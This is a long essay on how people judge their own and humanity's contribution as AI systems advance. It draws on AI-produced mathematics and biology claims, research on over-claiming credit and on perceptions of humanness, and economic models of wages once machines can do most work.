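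Lear calls this attitude radical hope, because Plenty Coups trusted that something good would come though he did not yet have the concepts to say what. He could no longer aim to be a great warrior in a world without war, but he could commit himself to his people's survival and let the meaning of courage change. The chickadee gave him a reason from Crow tradition to do so. At the ceremony in 1921 he laid his war bonnet and coup-stick on the tomb. This fits Lear's account, since Plenty Coups was giving up the old life with honour rather than pretending it could continue.

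Lear bases much of his argument on a few sentences that Plenty Coups spoke through an interpreter as an old man. Plenty Coups also told Linderman that he had seen for himself what happened to the Crow when the buffalo went away. He seems to have remembered those years well and not wanted to talk about them, so he may have been expressing grief or declining to answer. Lear admits that he is asking what Plenty Coups might have meant and can't establish what he did mean.

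Historians have also documented many events from the years in which "nothing happened." In *Parading Through History* (1995), Frederick Hoxie describes how the Crow built new political institutions on the reservation. Families kept their clans and language. Lear could answer that a people can survive while one of its ideals becomes impossible. In that case, though, the collapse was narrower than "nothing happened" suggests, and it fell hardest on men who had lived by war.

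One can also doubt how much the hope achieved. The Crow kept a homeland partly because their alliance suited the United States, and their territory still shrank from more than 30 million acres under an 1851 treaty to a little over 2 million today. They also lost the buffalo, many of their relatives and much of their power to govern themselves, and the officials who decided these things gave Crow interests little weight. Workers whose employer buys better software do not usually lose all that at once, so we cannot predict from the Crow case how they would feel.

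People can lose narrative centrality and not recover it in their lifetimes. Plenty Coups kept some agency and used it well, but he said he no longer had a story to tell. Lee had the opposite experience in Go. He had a good story but no influence over how the game developed.

### Mathematicians and the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of several famous conjectures and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

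The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By mid-October, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to check whether the formal statement matches the problem they care about and whether the result is new or important.

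Independent experts had not confirmed most of the results by then. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI also claims that a single AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results.

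Caution is reasonable because a claim made a year earlier turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, pointed out that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found answers in existing papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, then saw AI mainly as a way to save time on tedious work such as literature searches, with human experts reviewing its output.

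If even half of the 2026 results hold up, the model is doing the part of the work that Tao's description left to people, and people are doing more of the checking. The checking can be unpleasant. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* mentions Jake Boggan, who spent 24 years on a conjecture that the model reportedly proved, and says his comment does not make cheerful reading.

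Others say that mathematics was never just about getting answers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports their argument that work on a hard problem produces new techniques and shows how different fields connect. Mathematicians held this view long before AI solved such problems, so they did not invent it as a consolation. William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought people had objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, announced in 1976, because it did not help them understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it.

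On Thurston's view, mathematicians produce understanding for each other, so they still have a role when a machine's proof is correct but unreadable. That role depends on machines writing badly, and OpenAI has promised clearer papers. If a model explained its proofs better than any professor, people would still understand the mathematics and enjoy it, much as amateurs enjoy chess, but they would no longer have the job of producing that understanding for each other.

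Mathematicians have already found that being consulted doesn't mean they get to decide. Their advisory group had asked companies to disclose the prompts and computing costs behind such results. Engadget reports that OpenAI followed much of the group's advice but withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. An earlier, more bitter dispute followed OpenAI's claim in September to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

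### Who found the enzyme system?

A similar argument arose in biology after Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching genetic data for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme. The pattern resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction", as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

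Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had shared key results with Claude, which they had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report in the Irish Times, describes his worry that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

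No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached the model. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it as part of a larger system. Mestre says his group recognised this more than a year ago. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and outside scientists have called the result interesting but preliminary.

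How much the Copenhagen group contributed depends on whether Claude found the system independently. If it did, the world would have learned of the system in September even without the group, and their four years of skilled work brought the discovery no closer. If their unpublished results shaped the model's search, they contributed a great deal and got no credit. An outsider can't easily tell which happened, and neither can the researchers. As more scientists do their thinking in conversation with AI systems, they will find it harder to show what would have been lost without them.

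### Why games are a special case

Chess and Go survived after machines surpassed human players because audiences want to see people play, and sponsors pay for it. People often cite these games as evidence that humans will be fine after machines surpass them, but the games are famous examples partly because they survived. An account in Lantz's *Go Lives* attributes Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo to a couple of wealthy fans. He won 250 million won and a car for beating a program that would have easily beaten him on even terms.

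Most work has no such audience. A patient who needs a new drug wants it to be safe and effective, and will not refuse it because an AI system found the enzyme. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true. Some customers will pay extra for a human cook or carer, but they are also buying the person's company. Observatories and laboratories once employed people, called "computers", to do long calculations by hand. Their work had no audience, and the job disappeared when electronic machines took over. Some of them learned to program the machines.

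## Why do people put themselves at the centre of events?

People put themselves at the centre of events mainly because they know their own part better than they know other people's, and partly because it flatters them. Lee Sedol made himself the main character when he told the story of his defeat by AlphaGo, and experiments suggest that most people would have done something similar. Psychologists have found the same habit in marriages, research teams and nations. Altman is therefore probably right that most people will go on feeling like main characters, whatever AI does. But people can feel this way while badly misjudging how much they did, and contact with AI can change how human they think other people are.

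### Why shares of joint work add up to more than 100%

John Lennon once claimed to have written about 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", while Paul McCartney said the song was "80-20 to me". *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) uses their dispute to illustrate over-claiming, or taking more credit than one deserves. Some people over-claim deliberately, to win a bonus or a promotion, while others do it unintentionally because they notice and remember their own work more easily than anyone else's.

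Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly published one of the first studies of how people unintentionally put themselves at the centre of events in 1979. They asked married people how much they contributed to household activities such as shopping, childcare and financial decisions. The partners' shares added up to 103% on average, a small excess. But husbands and wives also claimed too much responsibility for starting arguments and making a mess, and vanity can't easily explain that.

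Uneven memory can explain it. Suppose four friends each spend ten hours cooking for a wedding. Each remembers all ten of her own hours but only six of the ten that each of the others worked. She counts 10 + 18 = 28 hours in all and claims 10/28 of the work, or about 36%. If all four do this, they claim 143% between them, though nobody has boasted. More generally, if *n* people do equal work and each remembers a fraction *r* of what every other person did, their claims add up to

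*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.6, the total is 125% for two people, 143% for four and 154% for eight.

Over-claiming does grow with the size of the group. In an experiment that Schroeder describes, 339 visitors to a Chicago museum competed in random teams of three or six to squeeze a handgrip as often as they could in a minute. Members' claims about their share of the team's squeezes added up to 104% on average in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. By the formula above, people in the small teams overlooked about 6% of what each teammate did. The same 6% would have produced a total of only 105% in the large teams, so people there must have overlooked more, about 15%. One likely reason is that people in a large group think of "the rest of the team" as a single colleague.

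People claim less credit when they think about their colleagues one at a time. Business students in study groups claimed less when they first wrote down the names of the other members, even though nobody asked them to estimate what those members had done. Co-authors of psychology papers, whose claims added up to 140% of the work on average, also claimed less if they first considered each other's contributions. Scientists who fall out over a discovery, as in the dispute about the enzyme system, may all be honestly reporting what they remember.

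Claimed shares that total more than 100% prove that someone is wrong only if the contributions can be added together, as handgrip squeezes can. But if two people carry a piano upstairs and neither could move it alone, each can truthfully say the job would have failed without him. Lennon and McCartney may both have been indispensable to "Eleanor Rigby", although they can't both have written most of it. A scientist who asks a good question and an AI system that answers it could both be indispensable in the same way. The scientist's productive role would then be large, even if she had done very little of the work.

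### The self as historian

In *The Totalitarian Ego*, Greenwald (1980) reviewed many findings of this kind and compared the self to a historian who rewrites the past for a totalitarian state. He wrote that people remember the past as if it were "a drama in which self was the leading player", which is close to Altman's remark about main characters. He was somewhat reluctant to use the word "totalitarian" because he thought habits that are undesirable in a government could be useful in a person.

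People tend to see themselves as more central to events than they are, which Greenwald called "egocentricity". In one experiment, people who performed in a group remembered their own performance better than what others did just before or after it. In other experiments, people behaved as though they could influence results that depended on chance, such as whether a lottery ticket they had picked would win.

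The psychologist Anthony Greenwald coined the word "beneffectance" for taking credit for success while denying responsibility for failure. In a 1967 experiment, people believed they were working in pairs on a test of skill, and the experimenter told them only how well the pair had done. They took credit for good scores and blamed their partners for bad ones. When the score was average, they tended to assume they had done well and their partners badly. Similarly, student football fans were more likely to say "we won" after a victory and "they lost" after a defeat.

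People also revise their memories to protect what they already believe. Researchers gave some people the correct answers to a set of questions and asked how confident they would have been without those answers. These people greatly overestimated what they had known. Greenwald thought such biases kept a person's knowledge organised and helped them act effectively, much as a scientific theory can keep a field organised while researchers disregard results that don't fit.

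Beneffectance, the tendency to take credit for successes but not failures, doesn't explain why the married couples over-claimed their faults too. They may have differed because a couple sees who leaves the dishes, whereas people who know only their team's score can take credit for the good results. That can't be the whole explanation, since Greenwald cites another experiment that found a strong bias even when people had enough information to judge their own performance better. Someone who sees only an AI agent's finished work is in much the same position as someone who knows only a team's score. They may take credit for the successes and blame the agent for the failures, though Greenwald's evidence concerns human partners.

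### Nations and invented territories

People claim too much credit for their groups as well as for themselves. Zaromb and colleagues (2018), in *We Made History*, asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. The national averages ranged from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia and added up to 1,156%. The countries' actual shares could not total more than 100%, or average more than 3% each, but the students' estimates averaged 33%. American students claimed 30%, well below the 55% that British students claimed, as Singal (2018) notes in *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*.

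Zaromb and colleagues described this as national narcissism, but Singal reports that differences in national pride and loyalty accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the estimates. The students in each country came from a single university, so they do not represent their nations.

The survey question about countries' contributions to history was vague. *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, a blog post about the study, points out that students could not answer "don't know" and may not have realised that the shares of all countries should add up to 100%. Nobody knows the true shares either. Contributions also overlap, since dozens of countries could each claim a part in the Second World War.

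*Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes an experiment with an invented country, which avoids most of these problems. Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues told 302 people about a country called Oloram and asked how much of its history one of its territories, Adivigan, was responsible for. They reminded people that the territories' shares should total 100%. When Oloram had five territories, people gave Adivigan 23% on average, close to an equal share of 20%. When it had 50, they gave Adivigan 12%, six times an equal share of 2%.

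In a later test with five territories, people who rated only one gave it 39%, but people who rated all five gave each 20%. More information about Adivigan made the error worse. When it was one of 20 territories, people who read detailed facts about its banks and trees gave it 36%, while people who knew almost nothing about it gave it 14%.

Nobody takes pride in Adivigan, so attention and knowledge can produce over-claiming without vanity, though pride can add to it. Putnam, Yamashiro and colleagues (2024), in *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism and numeracy*, asked people from 12 American states how much their home state had contributed to the country's history. People with an inflated view of their state claimed more for it, and people who were better with numbers claimed less.

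People know far more about what other people do than about what software does, so they may also overestimate humanity's share of the work once machines do most of it. If people judge AI as they judged the territories, a company could correct its employees' estimates by listing the tasks its agents did instead of saying that "AI helped".

### What people call human after reading about AI

AlphaGo's victories prompted two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, to study how people react when a machine does something that seemed to require a human. They noticed that people discussing such victories often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) explains that the psychologists drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with others.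 If AI had become a rival group, people might change their idea of what makes someone human.

Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They classed ten human attributes as shared with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things and doing computations. They classed another ten as distinctive of humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. Two hundred people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones. Humans were rated higher on all 20, even doing computations, a job that electronic machines took over from people decades ago.

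In Santoro and Monin's main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin called this the AI Effect.

Further experiments tested other explanations for the effect. One was that people were reacting only to the idea of a nonhuman thing with human qualities, and another was that they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect appeared even when the researchers simply told people that AI was improving.

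The psychologists had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but people didn't. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin stress that logic and language seemed no less essential than before. People raised their ratings of some attributes without lowering the others, so Simmons overstates the result by writing that their idea of human nature "narrowed".

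The result also doesn't necessarily mean that people felt threatened. Someone who has just read about clever machines may take "essential to being human" to mean "what distinguishes us from machines", and love is a sensible answer to that. People who began to define humans by feeling rather than reason in the 1960s, when computers first seemed to think, may also have been partly defensive and partly correct. In Stoffel's more flattering account of the exchange that followed Copernicus, people gave up pride in their position and gained pride in their intellect.

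Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Monin suspects that the effect has since grown, because people now hear about AI constantly. It could instead have faded as people got used to the news. Chatbots now tell jokes and appear to have personalities, so some attributes on the study's list of distinctively human ones may no longer seem so, and researchers repeating the study today would have to recheck the list.

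### When solved problems stop counting as intelligence

In its older sense, "AI effect" means the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Monin noticed this too. He told Simmons that people dismissed each advance as only "mimicry and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

Some of these revised definitions correct real mistakes. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do little except play chess. People were right to conclude that winning at chess did not require general intelligence, rather than call Deep Blue generally intelligent just to be consistent.

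A revision that would also exclude people is harder to defend. If a program's essay shows no intelligence because the program learned from other essays, the same objection seems to apply to most students. Critics can also avoid the charge of moving the goalposts by saying beforehand what would change their minds, as Hofstadter in effect did.

The two AI effects need not occur together. Santoro and Monin's participants still thought logic essential to being human, so they had not demoted it. They could also have believed that machines do not really reason.

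### Deciding who has a mind

Some people will deny that a machine has a mind however human it seems. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine robots that no one could tell from humans in appearance or mind. In their first experiment, they showed 204 people a photograph of either an obvious robot or a human, and told some of those who saw a human that it was an advanced robot. People felt most comfortable about meeting the human, less comfortable about meeting the supposed robot, and least comfortable about meeting the obvious robot.

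Later experiments found that people felt this discomfort because they believed such robots lack qualities that are hard to observe, such as a soul, consciousness or the ability to experience meaning. They believed this partly because the robots were not alive. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people do not judge such robots rationally. That conclusion seems too strong in the case of consciousness, since philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaves like a person would have any experiences.

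Their final experiment gives better evidence of bias. People who heard that the robots worked in hazardous environments were less willing to believe that the robots could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. A robot's job is not evidence of whether it can understand harm. De Freitas and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that people think kangaroos are less capable of suffering when they hear kangaroos called food animals. In both cases, people gave less moral standing to beings they wanted to use.

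People can also begin to see each other as less human. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. The researchers expected dancing to suggest more feeling, and people who saw the dance did think the robot had more of a mind. All participants then rated three proposals: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse staff with wristbands. Support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale after the dance and 2.64 after the parkour, although the difference for the wristbands alone could have been due to chance.

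Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation, in which people judge two things to be more alike once they see them as belonging together. People rated the robot higher when it seemed to have feelings, but still well below a human being. As they came to see robots and humans as more alike, they rated robots higher and humans lower.

The effect reversed when the robot was clearly superhuman. In a second experiment, 451 people saw the same videos and then rated people in general on a scale where higher scores meant seeing them as less human. Those who read an ordinary description of the robot gave an average score of 3.32 after the dance and 2.99 after the parkour. Those who read that the robot also had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision averaged 2.83 after the dance and 3.16 after the parkour. Kim and McGill attribute this to contrast and compare it to an earlier experiment in which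 people thought themselves less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. The result held after controlling for how threatened people felt by the robot.

The differences were about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Everyone in both experiments watched a robot, so we can't tell whether the dance made people seem less human or the parkour made them seem more human. If the effect is real, it concerns moral standing as well as self-image, because the people who saw workers as less human were more willing to make those workers' lives worse. AI systems that know far more than any person but talk like a sympathetic friend could make people seem either more or less human.

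### After longer use

Most of these experiments measured how people reacted to one article, picture or video. A person who talks to a chatbot every day for years might react differently. *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, an Oxford Internet Institute project on how prolonged use changes people's view of others, starts from the observation that little is known about this.

A survey of teenagers offers some evidence about habitual use. Pan, Xu and Ward questioned 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024 for *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. The teenagers rated humans and AI from 0 to 10 on their capacity to plan and do things on purpose, and on their capacity to feel. For planning, humans averaged 8.4 and AI 4.6. For feeling, the averages were 8.7 and 2.7.

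Heavier users saw a smaller difference between humans and AI. For each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, the gap was about 0.6 points smaller for planning and 0.8 for feeling. Heavier users rated AI more highly but did not rate humans significantly lower, so the survey provides no evidence that using AI had made them think less of people. Older teenagers rated people's capacities lower than younger ones did, but they did not use AI more.

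This does not contradict Santoro and Monin, because a teenager could believe both that AI has some feelings and that feeling is essential to being human. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether using AI changed the teenagers' opinions or whether those who already saw minds in machines used them more. The scale also counted uses such as unlocking a phone with one's face, which is very different from confiding in a chatbot.

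These ratings were about humans in general, not the teenagers themselves. A person could believe a little less that humans are special and still feel like the main character of her own life.

### Credit for art made with AI

People value art less when they think a machine made it. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 participants. In one, 119 people rated 28 images, half of them randomly labelled as AI-made. More than 70% said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels, but they still gave the supposed AI images lower ratings. The difference was largest for how expensive and skilful the images seemed, and much smaller for how bright, colourful or inspiring they were.

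The bias weakened when people did not have to compare the two kinds of image directly. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants that AI had made every image and showed others the same images without labels. The label mainly lowered ratings of price and skill. Most participants who believed that AI had made all the images still accepted the great majority of them as art.

People thought more highly of human work when they compared it with AI work. Horton and colleagues showed people two paintings and varied who had supposedly made them. When people believed a human had made the second painting, they rated it as more creative if they thought AI, rather than a human, had made the first. The researchers found this in one experiment and again in a preregistered one with 789 participants.

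People valued work that artists made with AI more than purely AI work but less than purely human work. They gave the artist more credit if they had first looked at art that AI had made alone. An artist who uses AI can therefore gain credit by inviting that comparison, without doing any more of the work.

These experiments measured what people said about pictures, not what they bought. An illustrator's clients may think she is more creative than the machine and still stop commissioning her if they can get a usable image for almost nothing.

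## Would the economy still need human work?

An economy with very capable AI would probably still have paid work for people, but it might not need that work. Economists disagree about this mainly because they have different views on whether machines will ever do every essential task affordably. An illustrator whose clients switch to cheap AI images can look for something else to sell. The usual reason to expect that she will find it is comparative advantage, the idea the economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade.

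### Comparative advantage with one person and one machine

A producer has a comparative advantage in something if she gives up less of other things to make it than anyone else does, even if she is worse at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 60 drawings or lay out 20 pages, while an illustrator can make 2 drawings or lay out 2 pages. The system is better at both jobs, but it gives up three drawings for each page it lays out, while she gives up only one, so she has the comparative advantage in page layout.

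If she and the system each spend half an hour on drawings and half an hour on pages, they produce 31 drawings and 11 pages. If she does only pages, she finishes 2, the system does the other 9 in 27 minutes, and in the remaining 33 minutes it makes 33 drawings. A publisher who employs both therefore gets two extra drawings from the same hour of work. The publisher will not pay her more than three drawings' worth for a page, since the system could lay out a page in the time it takes to make three drawings. Because the system still lays out most of the pages, its cost sets the price, and she earns the equivalent of six drawings an hour, three times what she could draw by herself.

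The theory guarantees this gain but doesn't determine how much six drawings are worth. If an hour of the system's time costs $200, a page costs $10 and she can earn $20 an hour. If the system's hourly cost falls to $1, a page costs five cents and she earns ten cents an hour, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. She would be no worse off if her food and rent had become cheaper by the same factor, but both depend on land, and the supply of land doesn't grow when software gets cheaper.

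The publisher hired her because the system's time was scarce, and every page it laid out meant fewer drawings. If the publisher can start another copy of the system whenever there is more work, the drawings get made anyway. She then saves the publisher only the cost of running that copy.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that machines could replace workers as they had replaced farm horses. He wrote this in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. Economists often assumed that a worker who lost a job in one industry could always find one in another, which Leontief likened to assuming the same of horses that lost their jobs in transport and agriculture. Farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by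 feeding their horses less, just as workers can delay automation by accepting lower pay, but tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food. A horse presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

Leontief also warned against taking high productivity as a sign that workers matter. He imagined a telephone exchange that replaces its 1,500 operators with automatic switchboards while handling the same number of calls. Calls per operator rise as the operators leave and become infinite when the last one is gone.

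Tractors replaced farm horses so slowly that the two seemed for a while to complement each other. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 1915 tractor sales booklet promised that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. A farmer who predicted the horse's future from those figures would have been badly wrong, as would anyone who predicted the future of chess from the years when people and programs played best together.

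People differ from horses in ways that matter more than their skills. Leontief joked that if horses could have joined the Republicans or the Democrats, Congress would have found the money to put 20 million of them out to pasture. Brynjolfsson and McAfee made the point seriously in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, excerpted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015). They write that people can own capital and can vote for policies that spare them the horse's fate, although capital ownership is very uneven and has become more so.

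This is a good answer to the fear that people would starve, but it doesn't show that the economy would need their work. A retired couple can live comfortably on dividends and a state pension because these give them claims on what others produce. Leontief likewise wanted shorter hours, earlier retirement and income from outside the labour market. He thought creative imagination was the one faculty machines could not replace, but the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 make that exception look less safe than it did in 1983.

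### Why we might not be missed

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what would happen to pay if machines could do everything. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines this as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, at some finite cost. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. People can go on working, so the amount done of any kind of work is

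*L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human work, *Q* is the computing power that firms devote to the job, and *α* is the computing power that it takes to replace one unit of human work.

Some work is a *bottleneck*, meaning that output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and logistics. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of this work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. He suggests hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics as examples.

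Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. This holds even for the bottlenecks where people have a comparative advantage. If people did all the farming and machines did everything else, growing computing power would multiply the output of everything except food, and extra food would become more and more valuable. Eventually, firms would gain by putting some of their computing power into farming too. Supplementary work can stay entirely human because its value never rises enough to justify using computing power for it.

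From then on, in Restrepo's model, an hour of someone's work is worth the computing power it saves. An hour of the illustrator's work saves a tenth of an hour of the system's time if she lays out pages, but only a thirtieth if she draws. She therefore lays out pages and earns a tenth of what an hour of the system costs. People in the supplementary jobs that firms don't automate earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would replace them.

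If *H* is the computing power that it would take to replace all human work, labour's share of total income can be no higher than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now all the computing power in the economy. *H* stays roughly fixed while *Q* grows, so the share tends to zero.

If an economy's output grows from 100 to 10,000 while total wages stay at 60, labour's share falls from 60% to 0.6%, but workers can buy as much as before. At the start, the machines are little use without people, so if everyone stopped working, output would fall by far more than 60. At the end, it would fall by only 60, and growth of 10% a year would make up the loss in about three weeks. When Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed", he means that workers' productive role would nearly vanish without a cut in their total pay.

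His own figures suggest this is some way off. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. The computers therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 of the world's eight billion brains. Their capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take roughly another 25 to 40 years to equal that of all human brains. But labour's share could fall much sooner, because the comparison with brains may overstate the computing power needed. Software that lays out pages, for example, does not have to imitate everything that goes on in a designer's head.

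Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up with lower wages than they had before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. But he compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all, so wages could fall far below their present level without contradicting his argument. The argument also covers only total wages, so some people could lose nearly everything while others gain. And people in the zone would need land and energy, for which they would have to outbid firms that use AI. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, though landlords would benefit more than tenants.

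How people lose their jobs depends on whether computing power or know-how limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when doing so becomes cheap enough, and workers move to other tasks gradually. If know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and wages in that job can drop at once. Workers whose tasks nobody can yet automate earn large wage premiums until firms automate the last of those tasks.

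### What if some tasks always need a person?

Restrepo assumes that the cost of replacing a person is finite for every task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat this as an open question. They model work as many small tasks of differing complexity, and machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and their wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them. Korinek and Suh add that scarce resources in fixed supply, such as land, may worsen the decline.

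This collapse does not necessarily contradict Restrepo's result about total wages. A skill that machines can't copy becomes very valuable as everything around it gets cheaper, so people who have that skill may have a lot to lose once machines can copy it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, explain why the tasks that machines can't do might matter so much. A car factory with unlimited engines and the same number of wheels as last year builds no more cars than last year. The two Stanford economists call such scarce inputs "weak links". If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of costs, output would be multiplied by

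(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero if the tasks can't substitute at all, and Jones and Tonetti think it is well below one. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with *σ* at one half, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. They put all mental work at a third of the economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by half with the same *σ*, or by less than a fifth with their preferred *σ* of 0.3.

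Jones and Tonetti think automation is important. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, because growth came from handing more and more tasks to fast-improving machines. They asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a method they call heroic. The estimate drops to 57% if *σ* is 0.1.

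They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed at its present rate. If AI makes every machine improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income cannot be infinite, so the model no longer applies at that point. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' dramatic ones to this disagreement about bottlenecks.

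Workers' share of income in the long run depends on how many tasks are left to people. If machines eventually do every task, all income goes to capital, as in Restrepo's model. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, nearly all income goes to labour, because machine-made things become so plentiful and cheap that people spend almost all their money on the few things only people can do. If people's share of the tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital's share of income stays at a little over a third. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from a healthy labour market in 2030 or 2040 which case we were in.

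*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers whether physical work might never go to machines, since reasoning has often been easier to automate than handling objects. If an essential physical job always needs people, and buyers always spend a fifth of their money on the physical part of what they buy, labour's share of income settles at a fifth. In the economy that grew from 100 to 10,000, wages would then total 2,000 instead of 60. This result requires that robots cannot do the job at any price. If a robot could do it for ten times the starting human wage, wages could never rise more than tenfold.

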